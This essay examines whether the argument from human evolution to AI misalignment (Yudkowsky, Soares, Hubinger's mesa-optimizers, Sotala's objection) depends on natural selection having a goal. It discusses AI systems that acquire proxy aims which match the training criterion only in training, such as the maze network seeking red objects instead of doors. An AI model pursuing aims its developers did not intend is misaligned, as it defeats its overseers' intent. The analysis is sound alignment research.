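# Whether the evolution-to-humans analogy for AI misalignment requires natural selection to be goal-directed

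## The argument from human evolution to AI misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something that the people who built it did not want. One of the best-known arguments for expecting misalignment compares AI training with human evolution. Natural selection produced humans through the genetic variants that spread best, yet people do not spend their lives trying to spread their genes. They care about food, sex, status, friends and music, and they invented contraception. Developers produce AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network until it scores well on a numerical test. The comparison suggests that these systems might also pursue something other than what their developers trained them for.

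The argument's main proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the argument to general readers. Critics object that natural selection has no goal for humans to have defected from. How much this objection weakens the argument depends on what the argument needs to assume about selection. The comparison alone does not make that clear, and analyzing it requires some biology and some background on how neural networks learn.

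### Natural selection and inclusive genetic fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. According to notes from EEHH Stanford, it occurs if and only if individuals vary in some trait, offspring inherit the trait, and the variation affects fitness. In *The Nature of Natural Selection*, the biologist Futuyma (2004) calls the process "nothing more than a statistical difference in reproductive rate".

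Fitness in the simplest sense is a count of offspring. That count misses something, because a variant's copies also sit in the bearer's relatives. A variant that makes its bearer help a sister can spread through the sister's children even if the bearer has fewer of her own. This is kin selection, which, as Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, explains, operates when the giver and the receiver of help are genetic relatives. Inclusive genetic fitness takes it into account: it measures how well a variant spreads, counting its effects on its bearer's own reproduction and on relatives who share it. Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states when a variant for helping will spread:

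$$rB > C$$

Here $C$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $B$ is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and $r$ is their relatedness, which is one half for full sisters.

Suppose a rare variant leads a woman to raise one child fewer, which lets her sister raise three more. The woman's missing child would have carried the variant with probability 1/2, so the variant loses half a copy on average. Her sister carries the variant with probability 1/2 and, if she does, passes it to half her children on average. Each extra niece or nephew therefore carries it with probability 1/4, and three of them add three quarters of a copy. The variant gains a quarter of a copy overall (in Hamilton's terms, 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1), and it can spread without either sister knowing any of this. If the sister raised only one extra child, the variant would gain 0.25 copies but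 lose 0.5.

### Loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a loss, a measure of error that is large when the network's outputs are bad and small when they are good. Training means adjusting the parameters to make the loss small on a set of training data. Developers keep other data back for testing, because a network might simply memorize its training examples (Hanada 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*).

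Gradient descent does the tuning. For every parameter, the computer works out how the loss would change if that parameter were slightly different, and then shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope and $\eta$ for a small step size. Suppose a toy network has one parameter $w$ and the loss $(w-3)^2$. At $w = 0$ the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the next value of $w$ is 0.6, where the loss is 5.76, and the one after that is 1.08, where the loss is about 3.69. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3. Real networks have billions of parameters, and each step normally uses only a sample of the data, which is why people call the method stochastic gradient descent.

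Much of the argument depends on the fact that the loss scores outputs. If a network has come to pursue something, that pursuit affects the loss only through the outputs it leads to, apart from coarse penalties such as one on the size of the parameters.

### The premises

In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why people have no instinctive interest in their own inclusive fitness, but he drew no conclusion about AI. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues applied the example to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called a trained network that itself searches for good options a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and the process that produces it the base optimizer. To illustrate, they used evolution as the base optimizer and the human brain as the mesa-optimizer.

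In 2022, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system becomes good at physics, bioengineering and psychology far beyond anything in its training, while whatever kept it well behaved in training no longer works. Yudkowsky made a similar prediction that year in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Chapter 4 of the 2025 book presents the argument to a general audience.

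The argument assembled from these texts has five premises and a conclusion. A dagger (†) marks each step that its proponents state in terms of a goal, optimizing "for" something, or defection.

1. † Natural selection produced human brains, and its criterion, the property that decided which variants spread, was inclusive genetic fitness. Yudkowsky's essay calls this a "single monomaniacal goal"; Soares writes of "optimizing apes for inclusive genetic fitness".
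2. † Human brains came to pursue other things, which went along with fitness in ancestral conditions. The goals in this premise belong to people, and nobody disputes that people have them. But Yudkowsky adds that the focus on fitness "was not faithfully transmitted", as though there had been a message to pass on.
3. † In new conditions, people pursue those things in ways that score poorly on fitness. This is where the language of defection comes in: in *AGI Ruin*, human intelligence "broke alignment" with natural selection.
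4. † Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that matter. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the 2025 book's online supplement, describes both as "optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior".
5. A powerful AI system will act in conditions unlike its training, and its abilities will carry over to them better than its good conduct will.
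6. † So an AI system may come to pursue something other than what its developers trained it for. Here the "for" is unproblematic, since developers do have intentions.

A separate argument supports the fifth premise. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects them whatever the system wants. Many tasks therefore push a learner towards the same skills of accurate thinking. Yudkowsky's list argues that aims are different, because training does not correct an aim that leads to good scores on every training case, however badly it would turn out elsewhere. Soares makes the same point by calling the aim a free parameter.

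The argument's proponents qualify the fourth premise, that the two processes resemble each other, more than any other. The supplement grants that selection has to work through a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent sets every parameter of the network directly and can absorb far more information. It uses this difference to argue that human kindness resulted from the genome's limited capacity and that AI training would not reproduce it. Yudkowsky expects readers to treat the difference as a reason to set the evolutionary case aside, and answers that human evolution is the only known case of an outer process producing a general intelligence. A single case gives a forecast some support, but not much.

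Judging by their asides, these writers don't seem to mean the word "goal" very seriously. Soares says that selection found general intelligence with "no understanding, foresight, or steering". *Thou Art Godshatter* describes an "Evolution Fairy" and a "blind idiot god" obsessed with fitness, but also says that there are as many evolutions as species, with foxes evolving to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape foxes. Another page of the supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, asks readers to imagine selection as an engineer hoping for a particular species, and puts "engineer" in quotation marks.

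Hubinger and colleagues make the argument most carefully. They distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching itself. Their definition of the base objective, "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using to select between different possible systems", can also apply to a mindless process. But their definition of an optimizer requires the system to explicitly represent an objective function, and it is far from obvious where natural selection would represent one. They still call evolution a base optimizer, but warn that the analogy will not survive intense scrutiny.

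Nobody in this debate thinks that selection has a mind. The open question is whether the argument still implicitly depends on describing selection as having goals, even after its proponents have rejected that description. Kaj Sotala made a version of this objection in 2023, in one of the replies that the review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* lists.

### Why people acquired other aims

The second premise rests on the idea from evolutionary psychology that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". Yudkowsky takes up this idea in an essay on Read the Sequences, citing John Tooby and Leda Cosmides's "The Psychological Foundations of Culture". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and an animal can carry it out without calculating fitness. Human taste buds suited a life of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, and they work the same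 way in a world of cheap chocolate.

*Thou Art Godshatter* traces human desires to their evolutionary causes. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn puts on fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. No animal brain could work out that sequence, but variants that made sugar taste good spread because the taste came within seconds of eating, and eating sugar was correlated with having offspring later. When hominids became able to plan, they planned how to get the things that already felt good. A human programmer might at that point have rewritten the whole system around one explicit aim, but selection proceeds by small heritable changes to existing bodies, and that rewrite would have been too large.

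Also, no one had a concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and a creature that tried to maximize it without knowing what raises it would have done badly. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about reproducing. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that stubbing it slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain needs no such reasoning. They add that early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA existed, so humans who cared about their genes would have needed an inborn model of them, which would have taken a long stretch of the genome to encode. They think machine learning may differ in this respect.

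All of these explanations rely on correlation, disadvantage and inheritance, so they would need no change if every account of natural selection omitted the word "goal".

As a machine counterpart, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The loss rewards reaching a door, but a network that sought red things would score the same as one that sought doors, so training does not distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the network may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. This thought experiment does not show how often networks turn out this way, but it does show how an acquired aim can differ from the training criterion without lowering the score during training, as the human case also illustrates.

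### Three conclusions

People who use the comparison draw conclusions of very different strength from it, and often in the same breath.

The weakest version of the argument claims only that selection on a criterion can produce a mind that does not pursue that criterion. One genuine case is enough to establish this. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than this. They call the analogy "to some extent, an existence proof" and offer the decision not to have children as a possible instance. They are agnostic about whether the problem is hard to solve, writing that it "may be that pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizers are easy to address", where pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizers are networks whose aims match the criterion only in training.

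A stronger conclusion is that the mind's behavior can depart very far from the criterion, or usually does. Soares separates this from the existence claim in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He hopes it is uncontroversial that people are "not literally optimizing" for fitness. He admits there is more room to dispute whether a future run by AI would be poor if AI systems valued goodness only in the way people value fitness.

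The book's supplement argues for the extent claim in *A lot of people want kids*. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that many people want children, so one might hope that AI systems would care about humans at least a little. In reply, they imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery, makes the child immune to disease and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, and conclude that parents love their children but are indifferent to genes. They argue that AI systems that cared about kindness in this way would pursue "only a pointless shadow of what any human would wish or intend". The extent claim relies rather heavily on this example, but the evidence for it is a guess about what parents would do with a technology that does not exist.

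The strongest claim is the difficulty claim, that even a process working towards a given aim tends to fail to instil it. Yudkowsky's list comes closest to stating this outright. He points out that humans do not explicitly pursue fitness, although selection shaped their ancestors "very strictly around this one thing", and he sees deep theoretical reasons to expect the same to happen again. He doubts that good aims will be any easier for gradient descent to find than a desire for fitness was for natural selection. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports the book's version of the claim, that whatever behavior developers train for, they will "almost certainly fail" to give AI systems drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training.

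Soares shares the premises of the difficulty claim, but his conclusion is much weaker. He flatly denies that he finds alignment extraordinarily difficult as a technical matter, and he grants that people have a better chance than natural selection had because they can foresee trouble and change the training. He is pessimistic because he thinks hardly anyone is working on the hard part.

Natural selection's lack of a goal matters most to the difficulty claim, because when we say that a process failed to instil an aim, we suppose that it was in some sense working towards one. The existence claim requires only that there was a criterion and that people do not pursue it.

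### The analogy inside the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares support the difficulty claim with more than the analogy. On a sympathetic reading, chapter 4 first uses evolution and examples of odd behavior in existing AI systems to show that the link between training and acquired aims is complicated and poorly understood. In one of its examples, human ancestors who liked sweet things got more energy, but their descendants make sucralose, a sweetener that provides none. This step alone implies that alignment requires care.

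The book adds that some of these complications are hard to notice and some are hard to repair. Some may appear only after an AI system has thought and learned for a long time, reflected on its own aims and revised them, or built further AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the situation would be different if developers could see every complication early and fix it easily. Their conclusion that alignment is out of reach at anything like the present level of understanding depends on these additional claims.

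Read this way, the analogy supports one modest premise among several, and that premise does not refer to any goal of natural selection. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson, who rejects the book's conclusion, paraphrases the premise as the claim that knowing how selection or training produced a mind "tells you little about what it will want" in other circumstances.

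It is understandable, however, that some readers thought evolution was the whole case. The book is written for a general audience and does not set out its reasoning as a derivation, and its supplement goes straight from birth control to what AI systems will do to friendliness. It is also not always clear whether "training" means a single run of gradient descent or the whole process in which developers inspect a system, dislike what they see and train it again. The analogy fits the single run better, because nobody inspected hominids between generations. For the longer process, the case depends on the claims that complications are hard to notice and hard to repair, which need evidence from AI systems.

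## The objection that natural selection has no goal

Hanson mentions no goal when he paraphrases the book's premise, but Soares and Yudkowsky describe selection in earlier texts as optimizing humans for fitness. Kaj Sotala and the pseudonymous user peralice object to that description in essays posted on the online forum LessWrong in November 2023 and January 2026, respectively. Soares had anticipated the objection in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, where he imagines a reader replying that natural selection "isn't really an optimizer".

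### The argument as its critics restate it

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, reduces the argument to three steps. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness. Humans did not end up explicitly optimizing for it, since they use contraception. So if developers optimize an AI system for human values, they shouldn't expect it to explicitly optimize for human values. Sotala calls the first step a technically incorrect shorthand and the second misleading. He thinks the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that an AI system would keep pursuing human values as it became more capable.

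The restatement in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (peralice, 2026) differs mainly in that it refers to a "goal" of evolution and says explicitly that developers produce AI systems in roughly the way evolution produced humans.

In the essay, peralice argues that evolution is not a person and has no goals. The essay also disputes the claim that humans do not share evolution's supposed goal, because most people want a future full of people like themselves. That comes close to wanting their genes to spread, if a gene is a unit of heredity and not a particular molecule. The third objection is that selection shapes a genome from which a brain later grows, whereas training shapes the finished network. Finally, peralice argues that researchers can now observe how AI systems behave outside their training, and that even poor evidence of that kind is better than an analogy.

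Given its title, peralice's essay is surprisingly mild about goals. peralice supposes that most people who use the argument already know evolution has no goal and are asking the reader to imagine one, and sees no fundamental problem with this. The argument can also be stated with a loss function instead of a goal. In that version, evolution is analogous to a loss function, humans do not want to minimize that loss, and so AI systems will not want to minimize theirs. This does not involve a goal of evolution, so the case against it has to rest on the other objections. peralice even accepts the existence claim. Sotala puts much more weight on what selection lacks.

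### Breeding moths for color

Sotala begins with an example in which 1% of a moth's offspring survive to breed and each survivor has 300 offspring, giving a fitness of 0.01 × 300 = 3. A variant that raises survival to 1.33% has a fitness of 4. If both types start out equally common, the variant makes up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

He then imagines owning 100 moths and breeding them to be lighter. One gene with a light and a dark variant affects their color, and each moth carries two copies of the gene. He breeds from every moth that looks light enough to him, which includes all the moths with two light variants, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark variants. Some moths with dark variants look light enough because other genes or the environment may also affect color. Each chosen moth contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm), and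 each gamete carries one of the moth's two copies.

| Variants carried | Moths | Moths the breeder keeps | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light variant grew from 120 copies (two in each of 36 moths and one in each of 48) to 5,400, so its fitness is 45. The dark variant grew from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. The light variant's share rose from 60% to 67.5%.

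The breeder in this story wanted light moths and didn't care about fitness. The two fitness values measure how strongly his choices favored the light variant. If he hadn't cared about color and had kept all 100 moths, both variants would have had a fitness of 50. If he had kept only the 36 moths with two light variants, the light variant would have had a fitness of 30 and the dark one a fitness of 0. The pickier the breeder, the larger the ratio between the two values. This is what Sotala means by calling fitness a measure of selection strength. He finds it natural to say that the breeder optimized for lightness and that lightness therefore gave an advantage in fitness, and very odd to say it the other way around.

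Sotala then points out that the equations stay the same if birds do the choosing. He concludes that natural selection, too, optimizes for particular traits, and that biologists can calculate fitness afterwards to see how strongly it did so. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) offers some academic support for his view. It examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under all four. That would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness".

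Philosophers of biology have a more technical version of this dispute. Some define natural selection by differences in fitness, and others by a causal link between a trait and reproductive success. *Trait-centered vs fitness-centered definitions* finds that the two camps have rarely engaged with each other, and argues that fitness-based definitions have trouble when selection acts in opposite directions on correlated traits. Suppose one variant makes an animal's fur both warmer and easier for predators to see. If the two effects cancel out, animals with and without the variant have equal fitness, even though warmth and visibility each affect which animals survive.

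### Traits that gain and lose their advantage

Sotala argues that natural selection, unlike the breeder, doesn't consistently favor the same traits. Most peppered moths in England used to be light, because birds had trouble seeing them. When industrial soot blackened some cities, dark moths became better hidden and more common. When pollution fell, light moths became more common again. Sotala says that if we wrote selection as a mathematical function, it would have selected for light moths, then dark moths, then light ones again.

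One might answer that fitness is the constant target, since average fitness was rising all along. The statistician R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, seems to support this. *Fisher, Fitness, and the Fundamentals of Population Genetics* (Hancock, 2024) explains that the theorem equates the rate at which average fitness changes with the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on. A variance is never negative, so selection by itself should only push the average up. Likewise, if the breeder's chosen moths mate at random and his standards stay the same, he will keep about 84 of the next 100 moths, up from 80.

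Sotala has two answers. First, "average fitness rose" can describe a population getting lighter at one time and darker at another, with each change in the air lowering the average in between. Second, the theorem rests on assumptions that fail when a variant's success depends on how common it is. He uses an example from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick, in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbors. To use invented numbers, suppose a bush among bushes leaves 10 seedlings and a rare tree among bushes leaves 12. Once trees are everywhere and shade each other, a tree leaves 6 seedlings and a bush leaves 3. The trees do better than the bushes at both stages, yet the average falls from 10 to 6.

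Selection among bacteria can cycle indefinitely. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills other bacteria and an antidote that protects them from it, and making each takes energy. While these bacteria are rare, the benefit of killing competitors outweighs the energy spent on the toxin. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin is a waste, and bacteria that make only the antidote spread. When the toxin has disappeared, the antidote is a waste too, and bacteria that make neither spread. The population is then defenseless, so bacteria that make both have the advantage again.

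These examples show that selection does not reliably raise a population's average fitness. They are all consistent with the weaker generalization that selection spreads whichever variant leaves more copies than its current rivals.

### Intention, representation and constancy

"Selection has no goal" can mean that selection has no intentions, that it represents nothing, or that it favors no constant trait. These objections weaken the three claims people base on the analogy to different degrees.

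Everyone in the debate accepts that natural selection has no intentions. This does not affect the existence claim. It does not affect the extent claim either, because how far people's conduct departs from what would best spread their genes does not depend on whether selection has a goal. It weakens only the difficulty claim, whose proponents can still say that strong selection on a criterion did not produce minds that pursue it, but cannot count this as a failed attempt at alignment.

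The complaint about representation is that nature contains no description of fitness against which organisms are compared. This matters to people who, like Hubinger and colleagues, define an optimizer by an explicitly represented objective. It also matters to a passage in Yudkowsky's 2022 list that Sotala quotes as one of his targets. There Yudkowsky says that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an explicit representation of it inside an AI system, and he gives humans and fitness as the example. If no one ever wrote fitness down as a function, the human case is a looser example than he suggests. But a network in training does not receive its loss function as input either. A computer uses that function to work out how to adjust the network. So the complaint weakens the difficulty claim less than it appears to, and it does not affect the other two claims, which concern what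 people pursue and how they act.

If selection had no consistent criterion, that could weaken all three claims, because there would be nothing in particular for people to have failed to pursue and nothing from which to measure their departure. It would weaken the difficulty claim most. Minds that evolved under constantly changing demands might well not have absorbed any single aim, but this would tell developers little about training with a fixed loss. Sotala relies on this contrast. Developers training an image classifier reward correct classification throughout, so he expects AI systems to be "much more likely to just do the thing they were selected for".

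### Why the moths changed color

Sotala's examples show that the favored trait changes, but not that the criterion for favoring it does. He describes selection as working, at any given time, on traits that are "in an important sense chosen at random". In the main reply under his post, a commenter accepts nearly all of his biology and agrees that calling fitness the objective is sloppy, but denies that the traits are "drawn from a hat". Moths get darker when darkness helps them survive and reproduce, and lighter when lightness does. That makes survival and reproduction a better candidate for what selection optimizes than a preference for color that keeps reversing.

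The commenter also rejects the inference from selection by a breeder to selection by birds. A breeder could choose light or dark at random, then control which moths mate until fitness matched that choice. In the wild, chance affects the environment, and the favored color depends on the environment. The same equations describe both cases, but the direction of causation differs.

Much of biology supports the commenter's view. Fromhage (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, defends fitness as the guiding principle of adaptive evolution, provided that biologists define it appropriately. The paper discusses the biologist George Williams's remark that organisms adapt to their environment and never the reverse, and argues that organisms come to suit their surroundings through changes towards higher individual fitness. The *Evolution* topic page on the forum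 LessWrong likewise describes evolution as having "a single clear criterion".

Another commenter on Sotala's post points out that even the favored trait can be constant if one describes it fully enough. When animals move from a cold place to a warm one, short fur becomes more useful than long fur. But selection favors "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur" in both places, and some animals do have this conditional trait. If one kept adding conditions until the description covered everything that affects reproduction, the trait would amount to fitness itself. On this view, it is impossible to select for fitness instead of particular traits, because selection for fitness works by favoring particular traits in particular places.

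The commenter who brought up the hat is right about the wild moths, as the predictions from each description show. Someone who thought selection was for darkness would have expected dark moths to keep spreading after the air cleared, whereas someone who thought selection favors whatever helps moths reproduce, and who knew about the birds and the soot, would have expected the reversal. Sotala partly concedes this when he says that one could describe the moths, more abstractly, as optimized for a color that fits their environment, since that description stays the same whether or not there is soot.

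He is right that the breeder's taste explains the fitness values, not the reverse. He is also right that a high fitness value doesn't cause a moth to survive. A bird overlooks a dark moth because the moth is resting on dark bark. But he also says that whatever gets selected has the highest fitness "by definition", which could suggest that the constant criterion is constant only because it is empty. Jason Rosenhouse, whom the essay *Tautology 5a* quotes, answers a similar charge by pointing out that there is "nothing tautological" in saying that birds find dark moths harder to see on dark trees. The definition connects fitness to spreading, but we can only learn which moths will spread from facts about birds and trees.

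Selection therefore has a consistent criterion, but it is much less specific than a breeder's preference, because it favors a definite trait only in a given environment. It is still enough for the existence and extent claims, because we can ask whether people pursue reproduction, and how well their conduct serves it, without knowing which traits helped their ancestors in every century.

The commenter and Sotala had a similar disagreement about the bacteria. The commenter compared evolution to the training of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A tactic might earn rewards early in training, against weak opponents, and stop earning them once every opponent had learned to defend against it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo is still rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. But making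 the toxin corresponds to a tactic. Losing would correspond to leaving fewer descendants than rivals, and selection never makes the bacteria that do this more common.

### Applying the moth argument to training

If fitness merely measures how strongly selection favors a trait, one can say something very similar about the numbers that developers use in training. A commenter who admired Sotala's essay did so for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards. In a basic method called REINFORCE, the update is

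$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,G\,\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s, \theta_{\text{old}})$ is the probability that the network assigned to the action $a$ it took in situation $s$, and $G$ is the total reward that followed. The slope gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely, and $G$ multiplies the size of the step, so doubling the reward doubles the adjustment. The commenter concludes that reward is "a measure of update strength, not the selection target".

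This is a problem for Sotala's contrast between evolution and training. He describes evolution by the traits it favors at a given moment, but training by its overall purpose, such as classifying pictures correctly. Another commenter asked why fitness should count as unreal and the training objective as real, when each step of training only follows whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch of data. Both processes have a constant criterion, which is leaving more copies than rivals in evolution and getting a low loss in training, while what each favors changes from moment to moment. Developers can keep their data much steadier than the climate was during evolution, but this is a difference of degree.

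Even a fixed criterion would not justify Sotala's optimism. The loss function in Hubinger and colleagues' imagined maze never changes, yet a network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same score during training.

### The part of the argument that Sotala accepts

Sotala first told the commenter that he sensed a subtle confusion but was not sure whose it was. He later drew a distinction that he said his essay had muddled. In the weak form of the argument, a behavior or goal that arose because it increased fitness persists even after it stops doing so. Developers who train an AI system to pursue something in one context therefore have no particular reason to expect it to keep pursuing that thing when the context changes enough. Sotala agrees entirely with this form, which goes slightly beyond the existence claim by adding advice about what not to expect.

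In the strong form, humans now do things "completely divorced" from fitness, so developers have strong reason to expect an AI system to depart from its training until its behavior is practically unrecognizable. This turns the extent claim into a forecast. Sotala thinks it requires evolution to have consistently optimized for a single coherent thing. If evolution didn't, people may fail to pursue fitness because there was never one thing for them to pursue. He says he took the strong form from what he read, and that other readers probably did too, but he doesn't insist that anyone holds it.

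The moth example weakens this reason for rejecting it, because reproduction was a consistent criterion even though the means of achieving it varied. Sotala also notes that selection gave people a mixture of motives, some of which serve reproduction directly (wanting surviving children) and some very indirectly (wanting to make great art). That is true, but the argument's proponents agree and use it to explain how people came to pursue things other than reproduction.

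His other reason is that people have changed less than the use of contraception suggests. Wanting sex was never enough to produce surviving children, since a baby dies if nobody wants to look after it. Limiting family size is not new either. Sotala cites *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children, and that among the Ayoreo of Bolivia 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can put them to work. Sotala infers that selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that people still use it. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children, while the other 78% had or wanted them.

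Readers of the post disputed how much these cases prove. One pointed out that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the dangers and physical strain of pregnancy. Another noted that many rich countries now have fertility below replacement, which forager societies did not. Sotala replied that low birth rates are recent and may not last, and that he gives more weight to the fact that most individuals still want children.

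The commenter who had started the exchange thought the weak form was the whole argument and saw no need for the strong one. Old drives, on this view, can produce entirely new behavior when people reason about how to satisfy them. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood that project and might have cheered the doctors. He thinks we would generally be happy with the result if an AI system extended its drives to new situations in the same way.

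Sotala asks whether our ancestors would recognize our motives, while the extent claim concerns how well our conduct meets the criterion that produced us. Even a system that kept its old motives perfectly would reassure developers only if training had favored the motives they wanted. The commenter who discussed REINFORCE mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. The commenter correctly counts this as a high degree of consistency, although the mouse did not reach the cheese.

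## Four senses in which a process can have a goal

People who dispute whether natural selection has a goal often mean different things by "goal". In the most demanding sense (a wanted goal), something has a goal only if it represents an outcome and wants it. In a weaker sense (a target), it has a goal if it corrects itself towards some outcome. In a still weaker sense (an as-if goal), it has a goal if people can describe or predict it well by treating it as though it wanted something. In the least demanding sense (a criterion), a process only has to keep or discard things according to some property.

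### Wanted goals

A woman who gets up to fetch a glass of water has a wanted goal. She has the water in mind, wants to drink it, and believes there is some in the kitchen. These mental states exist before she moves, so her action has an ordinary cause even though its goal is in the future.

It is harder to tell whether an animal has wanted goals. The philosopher Samir Okasha describes two tests in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), both from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. In one, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make the food unattractive to it. If the rat stops pressing, its pressing depended on whether it still wanted the food, and if it continues, it is acting out of habit. In the other, experimenters make the food depend on a different action, and the rat passes if it learns to switch. Dickinson argues that rats pass both. Okasha finds the switching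 test too strict, because an animal could act on a desire without being able to learn what causes what.

Clever behavior alone is weak evidence of planning. Portia spiders make detours around obstacles while hunting, even when this means losing sight of their prey, and they seem to study the ground before setting out. Experiments showed that the spider picks its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb, based on whether it sees horizontal lines, rather than by planning a route.

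### Targets

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, looked for a definition of purpose that would cover machines as well as animals. They considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its inner workings. On their account, purposeful behavior requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal indicate how far off the object is and the object responds by reducing the error. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully in this sense. A clock doesn't, because its orderly motion isn't directed towards any particular final state, and a gun doesn't either, because its owner can just as well fire it at random.

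The philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed this idea into what are now the usual cybernetic criteria. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines them roughly as follows:

- **Plasticity:** the system reaches a given outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- **Persistence:** when a disturbance within a certain range would otherwise prevent the outcome, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on course.

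The torpedo meets both criteria. It will reach the ship from many launch points, and if something pushes it off course, it steers back toward the ship. The words "within a certain range" are necessary because every such system has limits, just as a thermostat cannot keep a roofless house warm.

The biologist Daniel McShea uses the same two criteria but treats them as typical signs of goal-directedness, not as a definition. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (2023), he argues that the guidance nearly always comes from a larger field surrounding the thing that moves, such as the sound from the target ship or the chemical gradient that a bacterium follows to food. He also thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees, and *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea 2020) discusses how to measure it. He considers even an evolving lineage goal-directed, with its ecology as the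 field, though he denies that any intention guides it.

If behavior alone defines a system's target, it is hard to say what the target is when the system never reaches it. A salmon may swim towards a stream that has dried up. Rosenblueth and his coauthors describe machines that overcorrect, swing further each time and miss altogether. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. It is hard to tell from this behavior whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird. Asking what it would do if a mouse appeared doesn't settle the matter, because it would also go for a bowl of cream, and it might abandon the mouse if its owner offered it salmon. Tugby doubts that anyone can repair the definition with "what if" questions without making it circular or empty.

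Okasha would look inside the system for a representation of the goal. That works better for cats than for natural selection, which doesn't seem to contain any representation of fitness. He also doubts that everything with a target belongs to a single natural category. A tadpole becomes a frog, an injured salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds its home stream, but we can't learn how one of these processes works by studying another. People may group them together only because they all look purposeful, and psychologists have found that humans see purposes too readily from an early age. So even if natural selection is persistent and plastic, it might have little else in common with other systems that are, such as torpedoes.

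### As-if goals and criteria

We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance" when we predict what a thing will do by supposing that it has certain beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. The prediction can be accurate even if the program has no desires.

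Dennett goes further and denies that there is a sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if you had them. According to Okasha, the only question for Dennett is whether the stance is useful. Okasha thinks Dennett may be right about the line, but points out that a blurred line can still have clear cases on either side. A biologist who explained the Portia spider's detours by its beliefs would be wrong about how the spider finds its way. Biologists who use as-if language usually leave the question open. The summary *Concepts of agency in biology* describes such language as neutral on whether the organisms really are agents.

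Having a criterion requires much less. A sieve with five-millimeter holes keeps the stones too big to fall through, so its criterion is size. In the same sense, natural selection's criterion is leaving more copies than rivals do.

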